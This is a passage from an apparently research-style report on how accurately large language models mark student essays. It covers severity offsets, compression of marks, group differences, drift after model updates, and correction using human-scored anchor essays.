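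The study also helps explain the generosity to short essays. On ASAP 2.0, essay length correlated at 0.71 with the raters' marks and at 0.47 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Given the spread of each set of marks, an essay 150 words shorter than average scored about 0.7 points lower with the raters and 0.3 to 0.4 points lower with the model. A model that is slightly harsh on the average essay could therefore be slightly generous to a short one. This depends on the raters, because on ELLIPSE their marks correlated less with length than the model's did (0.18 against 0.33), so the model should have been relatively harder on short essays.

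### How many essays it takes to measure an offset

Kucia and colleagues propose correcting a model's marks with a small set of human-scored essays, and they calculated how many essays are needed to detect an offset. They started with five essays and used bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 samples of five from them with repeats allowed, to estimate how much the offset might vary by chance. If the middle 95% of the resampled offsets lay on the same side of zero, they counted the offset as detected. Otherwise, they added five essays and repeated the test.

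On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough in at least nine cases out of ten, and 85 were always enough. On ASAP 2.0, the median number needed was 10. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the full rubric needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other, because its offset was so close to zero.

These numbers are too low for correcting marks. With five essays, the method reports an offset whenever all five errors are in the same direction. For a grader with no offset, that would happen by chance about one time in sixteen, and each further check could produce another false alarm.

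Detecting an offset also takes far fewer essays than measuring it. For grammar on ELLIPSE, the published figures imply that the gap between the model's mark and the human one has an SD of about 0.63. With five essays, the margin of error on the average gap is at least 1.96 × 0.63 ÷ √5, or 0.55 points. The offset of −1.04 could then be anywhere from about −0.5 to −1.6. The sample needed for a chosen margin is

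number of essays = (1.96 × SD of the gaps ÷ margin)²

| Margin of error | Grammar, ELLIPSE | Overall mark, ASAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 points | about 25 | about 45 |
| ±0.10 points | about 150 | about 285 |

With enough anchor essays, correcting for the offset can substantially reduce the model's error. Adding 1.04 to every grammar mark would cut its typical error from about 1.2 points to 0.6. Correcting its overall marks on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric would barely change them, because the offset there was only −0.05.

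### How a rubric's weights change the offset

When an overall mark is a weighted average of trait marks, its offset from the human raters' mark is the same weighted average of the trait offsets. In DREsS, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was lenient by 0.18 points on content, but severe by 0.24 on organisation and 0.50 on language. Its overall mark can therefore be lenient or severe, depending on the weights.

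| Content | Organisation | Language | Overall offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.31 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | +0.07 |

The second row roughly matches the scoring of the Texas essays, which gives six points for ideas and four for conventions. If organisation and language are weighted equally, the model becomes lenient once content counts for more than about two-thirds of the mark.

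Other models may be harsh or generous on different traits. GPT-3.5 was harsh on all four traits of the ASAP stories, while Mathew and colleagues cite a study of German school essays in which GPT models overrated content. When an essay gets a single overall mark, the weight of each trait is usually unstated, so raters and a model may disagree only because they weight the traits differently.

### Differences between groups of students

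An average offset can hide differences between groups of students. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, looked for such differences in GPT-4o's marks for about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays. The Learning Agency, which helped build the collection, had withheld these essays from the public release, so the model could not have seen their scores in training. The prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive it.

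GPT-4o's average mark was 3.10. The difference from the raters' average was statistically significant in every group except Asian or Pacific Islander students and American Indian or Alaska Native students, but it was always less than half a standard deviation, the threshold the researchers used for practical importance. The larger problem was that GPT-4o's marks were bunched in the middle of the scale. It gave more 3s and 4s than the raters did and no 6s, although the prompt gave the share of 6s as 0.61%, or only about 32 essays in a set of this size.

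The researchers also compared GPT-4o's marks between groups:

| Groups compared | Difference in GPT-4o's average marks, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander and Black students | 0.71 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other students | 0.38 |
| English learners and other students | 0.34 |
| Girls and boys | 0.08 |

These gaps are differences in marks, not in offsets. The raters also gave higher average marks to Asian or Pacific Islander students than to Black students, so the first gap doesn't show that GPT-4o treated the two groups differently from how the raters did. Burleigh and colleagues point out that a better test would compare essays of equal quality. Dylan Wiliam, commenting under the article, objected that the analysis assumes the human marks are right, when some recent studies have found that LLMs follow the rubric more closely than human raters do.

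GPT-4o was much harsher in an earlier test without sample essays. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) of ETS, a large American testing organisation, compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 13,121 student essays, on a scale from 1 to 6. The model averaged 2.8 and the raters 3.7, an offset of −0.9, according to *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024). The Hechinger Report noted that GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays with a human mark of 5. The sample essays and percentages in the Learning Agency's prompt may account for much of the contrast, though the two tests also used different essays.

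Not every early test found the models harsh. In a separate analysis by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Arizona State University, AI marks were too high as often as they were too low, according to FutureEd. The Hechinger Report says the team compared ChatGPT with human raters on 1,800 history and English essays, again without giving it sample essays. Tate, who led the team, judged ChatGPT to be about as good as an average busy teacher.

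In the ETS study, Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a drop of 1.1 points compared with 0.9 for all students. Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra penalty, but compression alone could produce it. The raters placed Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, while GPT-4o placed them 0.4 above its own average. If GPT-4o's marks rise by only two-thirds of a point for each extra human point, any group averaging 4.3 from the raters would average 1.1 points lower from GPT-4o.

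Comparing essays with the same human mark would help to separate compression from bias. Human marks contain random error, so the essays by Asian American students, the higher-scoring group, would probably be slightly better than their marks suggest, and an unbiased model would score them slightly higher. If GPT-4o still gave them lower marks than the other essays, compression could not be the reason.

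## Twelve models grading the same Brazilian and American essays

The studies so far used different models, prompts and essays, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the models. In Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, up to twelve models marked the same essays three times each, under a plan fixed before the main data collection. Eleven of the twelve models were stricter than the human markers on 977 Brazilian essays, and every model tested was stricter on 1,400 American essays. The models also differed from one another far more than two trained humans did.

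### Twelve offsets on one set of essays

The Brazilian essays come from Essay-BR, a public collection of practice essays for the ENEM, the national exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. Markers give 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2022): formal written Portuguese, understanding of the topic and genre, use of evidence and argument, the language that links an argument together, and a proposal for solving the problem. Totals run from 0 to 1000.

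Sunkavalli chose essays on eight topics to cover the range of human marks. The models used a Portuguese version of the rubric and returned all five scores in one short reply.

The table gives each model's offset, its correlation with the human marks and its typical error (the root mean squared error). The last column shows the typical error that would remain if the offset were zero. It follows from the offset and the typical error, because the square of the typical error equals the squared offset plus the variance of the errors.

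| Model | Offset | Correlation | Typical error | Without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
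| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The correlations do little to distinguish these models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but was the third-strictest model. Without their offsets, all the models except Llama 3.3 would have almost the same typical error, so most of the difference in accuracy between them comes from severity. Llama 3.3 would still have a larger error because it spread its marks more widely than its modest correlation justified.

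The strictest model, Sonnet 4.6, and the most lenient, Llama 3.3, were 219 points apart on average. *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese* (Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá, 2024) says that in the official exam, an essay goes to a third marker if the first two markers' totals differ by more than 100 points. On the logit scale, the two models were 2.72 logits apart. When Llama 3.3 is equally likely to give either of two adjacent scores, Sonnet 4.6 would give the higher one about 6% of the time.

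None of the models was especially accurate, either. Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations (SDs) of the human marks, so one SD is about 180 points. A grader that gave every essay the average human mark would therefore have a typical error of about 180 points, and seven of the twelve models had larger errors than that.

### The same models on American essays

The American essays came from four of the ASAP tasks, including the letters about computers (Task 1) and the stories about patience (Task 7). Eleven of the twelve models graded them, because the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The offsets below are percentages of each task's score range.

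| Task | Mildest model | Strictest model | Average of 11 models | Gap between two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −42 | −24 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −4 | −27 | −14 | 0.8 |
| 7 | −24 | −39 | −31 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −1 | −25 | −8 | 1.0 |

On average, the models marked the letters about 1.2 points too low on a six-point scale, and the stories about 3.7 points too low out of 12. Earlier tests with other models also found marks that were too low on both tasks.

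The gap between the most lenient and strictest models ranged from 15% to 33% of the scale. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with the gap between two human raters is a little unfair, because a larger group usually contains more extreme members. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two raters' did.

A model's severity on the Brazilian essays was a poor guide to its severity on the American ones. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient in Brazil but too strict by 19% of the scale on the American essays, while Sonnet 4.6, the strictest in Brazil, was in the middle of the group. Relative to the other models, individual models shifted between the two sets by up to 0.84 human SDs in one direction and 0.42 in the other. The two collections differ in language, age group, genre and raters, so many things could be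 responsible, including the form of the rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall mark on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones, individual models shifted by up to 0.79 SDs, not all in the same direction.

The wording of the rubric mattered too, at least in English. Sunkavalli reworded the rubric in each language without changing its meaning and ranked the models by severity again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubrics and 0.56 for the English ones. About one pair of models in eighteen changed order in Portuguese, and more than one in five did in English. The English result fell below the minimum of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. The models still differed widely under the new English wording, by 26% of the scale on the letters instead of 33%, but it would be unwise to call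 any one model the strictest grader of English essays based on a single prompt.

### Testing for real compression

On the Brazilian essays, the models seemed to compress marks heavily. They averaged 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest. But each essay had only one human mark, so regression to the mean could account for much of this. Given an SD of 180, the human marks for the weakest and strongest fifths should be about 500 points apart. If those marks had a reliability of 0.5, a machine that gave every essay its true score would put the two groups about 250 points closer together than the humans did. The models put them 278 points closer. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Brazilian figures as upper limits.

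The ASAP essays allow a better test, because two raters marked each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and then compared the models with the second rater. For example, the essays the first rater marked at 2 might have an average true quality of 2.5, and those marked at 5 an average of 4.5.

| | First rater gave 2 | First rater gave 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second rater's average | 2.5 | 4.5 |
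| Perfect machine's average | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Perfect machine minus first rater | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Perfect machine minus second rater | 0 | 0 |
| Compressing machine's average | 3 | 4 |
| Compressing machine minus second rater | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The perfect machine's marks look compressed when compared with the first rater's but not when compared with the second's, because the second rater's chance errors didn't affect how the essays were sorted. In the second comparison, marks look compressed only if the machine really does compress them.

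All eleven models showed this pattern on both the letters and the stories. The median model's marks fell relative to the second rater's by 0.72 points across the quality range on the letters and by 3.28 points on the stories. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater's marks with the second's in the same groups. That trend went in the opposite direction, as expected from chance errors, so chance errors can't have produced the models' result.

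Task 2 showed no compression. The pattern reversed on the long narratives of Task 8, and the median model's score increased by 2.04 points out of 25 relative to the second rater's as quality rose. LLM graders therefore compress scores on some tasks but not on others. Compression also appears in LLM marks for British psychology assignments.

On these two tasks, the compression that Sunkavalli says flatters the weakest writers helps them only relative to stronger writers. The average offset on the letters is −1.2 points, so if the offset dropped by 0.72 from the weakest letters to the best, a typical model would still be too strict with the weakest and even stricter with the best.

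### When a provider updates the model

Five pairs in the Brazilian test consist of an older model and its successor, so their marks show what would happen to a school that upgraded its grader and changed nothing else. (The shifts come from unrounded offsets, so two of them differ by a point from the rounded offsets in the table.)

| Change | Offset before | Offset after | Shift | QWK before | QWK after |
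|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance, and they went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would fall by 133 points, or about two-thirds of a score step on every competency, even if its students wrote as well as before.

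Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a model's severity but leaves its agreement with human markers about the same. The prediction failed in four of the five pairs, where quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) clearly changed. QWK depends on the square of the gap between the model's average score and the human average, so it falls when an update widens the gap and rises when an update narrows it. Drift can still be silent if an update moves a model to about the same distance on the other side of the human average. This happened with the Llama pair, which went from 30 points too high to 40 points too low, and QWK barely changed despite the 71-point shift.

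All the models ran on one commercial hosting platform, so changes to the platform's software could have caused some of these shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out in a different setting by using downloadable models whose weights can't change. They had successive versions score machine-learning research proposals, and each of the three updates went wrong in a different way.

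Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about a third of an SD higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Gemma 4's average was close to Gemma 3's, but it scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 SDs lower and the strongest third 0.43 SDs higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Subtracting an offset helps correct for the Qwen update, but it barely reduces the Gemma differences and can't fix Mistral's scores.

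Newer versions can also be much stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest Opus model in Sunkavalli's panel, but Anthropic had released four more versions by September 2026. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Opus 5.5 rated good enough to accept was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Opus 4.6. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings still correlated at 0.73.

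Telling the models how generous to be didn't fix this. When Guo stated in the prompt that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 gave accept-side ratings to 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 to 12%. This test used conference papers rather than school essays, but a teacher who tries to control severity by describing the expected distribution of marks should probably check that it works.

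### Marking the same essay again

An LLM can give the same essay different marks on different occasions, and averaging several attempts greatly reduces this inconsistency. In the Brazilian data, repeated marks from the same model for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three attempts reduces this to 25 points, and averaging ten reduces it to 14. For most of the models, a single mark already met the usual reliability standard of 0.80, and the others needed only two.

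However, averaging several marks from the same model does not correct its offset. The average of ten marks from Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too low on average, and the extra precision might make it look more trustworthy than it is. Using several models would only partly help, since the average of all twelve was still 88 points below the human markers.

Much of the inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Sunkavalli mostly used 0.7. At a temperature of 0, one model repeated its marks exactly, and the marks of the others varied at least 38% less. The average mark changed by no more than 9 points out of 1000, so severity does not depend much on temperature.

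As planned, Sunkavalli also tested whether the models could match human accuracy. The benchmark was the typical gap between the two trained raters on each ASAP task, and the best model beat it on only one of the four tasks.

| ASAP task | Best model's typical error | Typical gap between the raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The plan didn't specify how many tasks the models had to win. Sunkavalli took the stricter reading and counted the prediction as a failure.

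### Correcting a model with anchor essays

Since severity is measurable, it is also partly correctable, by subtracting an offset measured on anchor essays.

Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian data 200 times, each time drawing anchors at random, correcting each model, and checking the result on 400 other essays. The table gives the average over all the models.

| Correction | Typical error |
|---|---|
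| None | 191 |
| Subtract the offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Subtract the offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Subtract the offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight-line correction, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Match the distribution of human marks, 100 anchors | 178 |

Ten anchors achieve most of the possible improvement, which seems surprising given how badly they measure the offset. The reason is that errors combine as squares. If E is the typical error left after a perfect offset correction, an offset estimated from n anchors is itself wrong by about E ÷ √n, so

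typical error after correction = E × √(1 + 1/n)

E averages about 160 points across the twelve models. With ten anchors, the estimated offset is typically off by 50 points, but this should raise the error on an individual essay only from 160 to 168 points. With 100 anchors, the error should be 161 points. These predictions are within about a point of what Sunkavalli found.

A class average, though, is off by the full 50 points, because every student's mark is off by the same amount. Comparing schools or years therefore requires many more anchors than just reducing the error on each essay.

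The last row of the table shows equipercentile equating, which replaces each machine mark with the human mark at the same rank, so that the corrected marks have the same distribution as the human ones. This method would have done poorly even without overfitting (following chance patterns in the anchor sample too closely), which Sunkavalli blames for the result. When two sets of marks have the same mean and SD, their mean squared difference is 2 × SD² × (1 − correlation). With an SD of 180 and the models' average correlation of about 0.515, the square root of this, or typical error, is 177, almost exactly what Sunkavalli reports. The best straight-line correction leaves a typical error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154, which also matches the table.

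Even the best correction was only moderately more accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Machine-learning models fitted to human marks also make large errors on these essays. Utino and Mann (2025), in *From Zero-shot to Self-generated References*, report typical errors of 159 and 164 points on Essay-BR for two such models, which use measured features of the text, against 160 to 209 for five LLMs given no examples. Showing the LLMs one high-scoring essay on the same topic cut their average error from 177 to 163. The sample of essays differed from Sunkavalli's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the remaining error comes from the human marks.

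### At the pass mark

Sunkavalli also looked at how a severe model, Nova Lite (offset −148), would affect students at a pass mark of 600. The percentages are shares of all essays, including those that deserved to fail.

| Correction, with 100 anchors | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Subtract the offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Match the distribution | 14% | 14% | 28% |

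"Wrongly" here means only that the human mark was on the other side of 600.

Adding 148 points to every mark has the same effect as lowering the pass mark to 452. It passes most of the students whom the model had wrongly failed, but it also passes many weak essays, because Nova Lite can't rank essays well enough to tell the two groups apart. The corrected model would pass about 6% more of the students than the humans did. Matching the distribution makes slightly more mistakes, but the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, so the overall pass rate is right.

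The better correction depends on the decision. If failing means an extra lesson, a school may prefer to fail too many students, but for university admission, keeping the number of places fixed may matter more. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

The uncorrected models' error rates were no better on the American letters. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second rater as the reference, the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the letters (median 66%), compared with 4% for the first rater.

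### Noticing that the model has changed

A school can also use anchor essays to check whether a model update has changed the marks. It can have the old and new versions mark the same essays, then test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. This requires no new human marking, because it compares only the two versions.

Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, the 19-point shift in Claude Opus, took about 100. Suppose the differences between two versions' marks have a standard deviation of 50 points, near the low end of what Sunkavalli observed. With 20 essays, the average difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a 19-point shift could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the margin is about 10 points.

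Watching QWK for changes is less efficient. A QWK alarm using 20 essays would have detected the 133-point shift in Claude Sonnet 77% of the time. QWK also doesn't show whether the new model is stricter or more lenient, which a school must know to correct its marks.

Remeasuring the offset after each update removes the shift on average. Sunkavalli estimates that with 100 anchors, the correction for the Sonnet update would be within 13 points of the right value 95% of the time.

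These figures assume that the anchors resemble the essays the model will mark. In Zhang and Yang's study, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SDs stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 anchor proposals but 0.73 SDs stricter on a larger pool. The two versions placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off before correction with the anchors, and 19% after.

The hosting platform can also change a model without announcing it. To check for this, Sunkavalli had every model mark the same twelve essays at a temperature of 0 at three points in the study. This check revealed the loss of access to Sonnet 4 within hours.

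### Rankings and halo

Two further predictions did not hold up. One was that severity distorts the rankings people use to choose a model. Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset on half of the Brazilian essays, removed it from the marks on the other half, and ranked the models by QWK before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of models changed order. But the largest reversal involved a QWK difference of 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so these changes could easily be due to chance. The test was rather weak, since all twelve models' QWK values lay between 0.18 and 0.38 and it could have missed a reversal half as large as that range.

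The other concerned halo, the tendency for a marker's overall impression of an essay to influence the marks for separate traits. The planned analysis suggested that LLMs show more halo than trained people, but it compared LLM marks on Brazilian essays with human marks on American ones. When Sunkavalli collected LLM trait marks on the American essays as well, no model showed more halo than whichever of the two human raters showed more, so the question remains open. In a small test on the Brazilian essays, asking for each competency in a separate request roughly halved the halo. That may be worth the extra cost to a teacher who wants to tell students which skill to work on.

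### How good the Brazilian human marks are

The offsets on the Brazilian essays are only as meaningful as the human marks used to calculate them, which came from practice websites instead of the official exam. In the extended version of Essay-BR, Marinho and colleagues took 4,932 of the 6,579 essays from Vestibular UOL and 798 from Educação UOL. Most of the rest came from an older research collection, and they converted its scores from a different scale.

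Silveira and colleagues asked two experienced graders to re-mark essays from the practice site Educação UOL using the official handbook. The graders' totals differed from the site's by more than 100 points on 72% and 66% of the essays, but they differed from each other by that much on only 37%. Their typical differences from the site's marks were 264 and 238 points, about the same as the typical error of Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model in Sunkavalli's panel. Differing that much from a practice site's marks therefore does not prove that a grader is bad.

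Nobody has checked the marks from Vestibular UOL in this way. They are higher than marks in the official exam, and Silveira and colleagues attribute this difference either to lenient marking or to weak essays never reaching the site. If the marking was lenient, it explains some of the models' apparent severity.

Marks in the extended Essay-BR average about 630, compared with about 590 in the official 2022 exam. Even if lenient marking accounted for the entire difference, nine of the twelve models would still have been too strict by this rough estimate. The 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on the human marks.

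The text of the essays may also have contributed a little. Silveira and colleagues found markers' comments and broken sentences left in the original version of Essay-BR, and a model could have counted these as the student's mistakes.

Sunkavalli also limited each reply to 100 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left the models no room to reason before giving a mark. Models that first write a critique might be stricter or more lenient. In Guo's study, much of the change between Opus versions came from the critiques. When the models rated critiques with the scores removed, critiques by Opus 5.5 led to acceptance 35 percentage points less often than those by Opus 4.6.

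One author did the audit, with substantial help from LLMs in collecting the data, running the analysis and drafting the paper. The evidence that the plan came before the data is a record in the author's own files, and the public copy dates from after the data collection. But all the marks are public, so others can check the offsets.

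## Undergraduate essays that ChatGPT marked higher than lecturers did

ChatGPT mostly gave first-year bioscience essays at a British university higher marks than the lecturers did, whereas almost every model in Sunkavalli's audit marked below the human raters. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT, each in four ways, and its average mark was higher than the lecturers' in seven of the eight tests. The size of the gap depended heavily on how the researchers ran the chats. With a new chat for each essay, one version averaged about one mark above the lecturers and the other nearly four below. When all the essays were marked in one long chat, both versions averaged about seven marks above the lecturers.

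### Fifty essays and eight tests

Each student wrote about 1,500 words on one of 21 questions and kept a log of how they researched and developed the essay. One academic marked each submission against seven criteria, some for the essay and some for the log. The rubric allowed only certain marks out of 100, such as 58, 62 and 65, and the overall mark was a weighted average of the seven criteria. From 450 submissions, Kay and colleagues chose 50 that covered as wide a range of marks as possible, though few had marks below 50 or above 80.

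The two versions were GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant, both used through ChatGPT's ordinary website. The last column of the table shows how much narrower ChatGPT's spread of marks was than the lecturers', averaged over the criteria.

| What ChatGPT received | Version | Average overall mark | Offset | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Lecturers) | | 66.1 | | |
| Rubric, new chat for each essay | GPT-4o | 67.3 | +1.2 | 2.9 |
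| | GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | −3.6 | 3.5 |
| Rubric, one chat for all essays | GPT-4o | 73.2 | +7.1 | 5.3 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 73.4 | +7.3 | 5.8 |
| Rubric and human marks | GPT-4o | 68–70 | +2 to +4 | 4.0–4.7 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 68–70 | +2 to +4 | 4.0–4.7 |
| Rubric, human marks and feedback | GPT-4o | 71.3 | +5.2 | 4.0–4.7 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 68–70 | +2 to +4 | 4.0–4.7 |

The +1.2 offset could easily be due to chance, so ChatGPT was clearly lenient in six tests and clearly severe in one. British universities usually award a first from 70, so the seven extra marks ChatGPT gave in the long chats raised the average essay from an upper second to a first.

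These figures come from a distributional model. An ordinary regression estimates average marks and assumes that every marker's marks vary equally. A distributional model estimates both the average and the variation for each marker:

mark = μ + essay effect + error

Here μ is the marker's average on a criterion, and the essay effect is higher for essays that the markers generally rate well. The error's standard deviation, σ, can differ between markers and between criteria. The lecturers count as one marker, and each of the eight tests counts as a separate marker.

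ChatGPT's overall marks varied less than the lecturers', with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 4.5 marks lower. The lecturers' standard deviation was a little over 6, judging by the standard error of their average (0.9 × √50), so ChatGPT's was between about 2 and 5. Its marks varied least in the long chats. ChatGPT was more generous on some criteria than on others, but in each test the spread of its marks was smaller than the lecturers' by about the same proportion on every criterion.

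The model probably overstates the narrowing somewhat. All nine markers share the same essay effect, and eight of them are ChatGPT, so the lecturers' σ includes their disagreements with ChatGPT about which essays are better. The raw marks also vary with the essay effect, which widens both sets and makes their spreads more alike.

### The 16-mark and 40-mark gaps

Cardiff University's press release *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports that the largest average difference was 16.1 marks and the largest difference for an individual essay was 40. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes the 40 marks as the gap between an AI grade and a human grade.

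In its long chat, GPT-4o gave an average of 16.1 marks more than the lecturers for content. ChatGPT marked one essay's organisation 40 marks higher than the lecturers did, the largest gap in 2,800 comparisons (50 essays, seven criteria and eight tests). Another of its marks for organisation was 37 lower than theirs. For overall marks, the largest gaps were 21 marks above the lecturers and 24 below. The paper's discussion section gives the 16.1 and the 40 without naming the criteria, which probably explains the confusion with overall marks.

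A single criterion can have little effect on the overall mark. *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same assignment, with the same length, term and number of questions. Content counted for 15% of that assignment's mark, the use of literature for 10%, and organisation and presentation for 5% each. If these weights also applied here, the 40-mark gap changed the essay's overall mark by two marks, and GPT-4o's generous marking of content accounts for 2.4 of its 7.1 extra marks.

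The other 65% would then come from the remaining three criteria: strategy, credibility and justification. ChatGPT's averages were closer to the lecturers' on these than on content or the use of literature. On justification, for example, its offset ranged from −7.4 to +3.6. This helps to explain why Kay and colleagues report large inflation on some criteria but still call the overall marks broadly similar. The similarity also applies mainly to averages, in which essays that ChatGPT marked too high cancel out those it marked too low. A course that marked only the essay, and not the log, might see much more inflation.

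Kay and colleagues expected ChatGPT to do better on content, structure and citations than on the more reflective criteria, and could not explain why the opposite happened. On average, ChatGPT marked presentation most severely, with GPT-4o 8 marks too low when each essay had a new chat. The rubric that Rutherford and colleagues describe defines presentation partly by colour, fonts and the balance of text and images. ChatGPT may have judged these badly if it worked mainly from the text, but the study did not test this.

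### Almost the same mark for every essay

To see how ChatGPT marked weak and strong essays, the researchers fitted a second model that predicted ChatGPT's marks from the lecturers'. For each extra mark from a lecturer, ChatGPT gave only 0.038 more, compared with 0.25 in the worked example of compression at the start of this report. The printed standard error and t-value for the 0.038 slope don't quite agree, but the slope is close to zero on either figure.

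The next table shows the predictions for essays that a lecturer marked at 50 and 80. For comparison, the middle column shows the average mark a second lecturer with the same standard would give if lecturers' marks had a reliability of only 0.5.

| Lecturer's mark | Second lecturer, reliability 0.5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 80 | 73 | 67 |

ChatGPT's marks rose by about one for every thirty-mark increase in the lecturers' marks. Regression to the mean alone could explain a slope this flat only if the reliability of the lecturers' marks were about 0.04.

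The lecturers' marks were noisy. Rutherford and colleagues had six academics, three of whom co-wrote the ChatGPT study, independently re-mark 25 essays. Their overall marks for the same essay often differed by 10 or more, and their marks on one criterion sometimes differed by over 20. So even a 20-mark gap between ChatGPT and a lecturer on a single criterion doesn't show that ChatGPT was wrong. Kay and colleagues suggest comparing ChatGPT's marks with marks that several humans have agreed on.

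ChatGPT's marks, by contrast, were consistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each marked 15 of the essays five times in separate chats, and the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between essays rather than between attempts. For overall marks, it was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. ChatGPT therefore marked quite consistently, but apparently rewarded different things than the lecturers did.

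That conclusion needs some caution, because the consistency test used only new chats, while the slope of 0.038 combines all eight tests and all the criteria. ChatGPT's marks varied most in the new chats and may have followed the lecturers' marks more closely there. A separate slope for each test would show whether they did.

Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric contributed to the compression. Neighbouring levels often differed by a single adjective, such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding". Lecturers learn from experience what their department means by these words, but ChatGPT had only the rubric's wording. The researchers suggest describing concrete differences between the levels instead, but did not test a revised rubric.

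### What one long chat does to the marks

Marking all the essays in one chat instead of in new chats raised GPT-4o's average by about 6 marks and GPT-5.1's by about 11, even though the rubric was the same. These increases are larger than the difference between the two versions in any of the four conditions. This matters in practice because a lecturer with many essays to mark might well paste them into the same chat one after another.

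The researchers speculate that ChatGPT kept readjusting its standard, so that its marks drifted upwards. They gave it the essays in the same order every time and did not check whether later essays got higher marks. Plotting the marks in that order would show whether they rose gradually. If they were high from the second or third essay onwards, ChatGPT may instead have settled on a generous mark early and repeated it, which would also explain why its marks varied so little.

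The standard error of 0.9 understates the uncertainty in the offset of about +7 because it treats the 50 gaps as independent, but in a long chat each mark can depend on earlier ones. Marking the essays in a different order might have produced a different average. Still, both versions averaged about 73, so the result seems unlikely to be a one-off accident.

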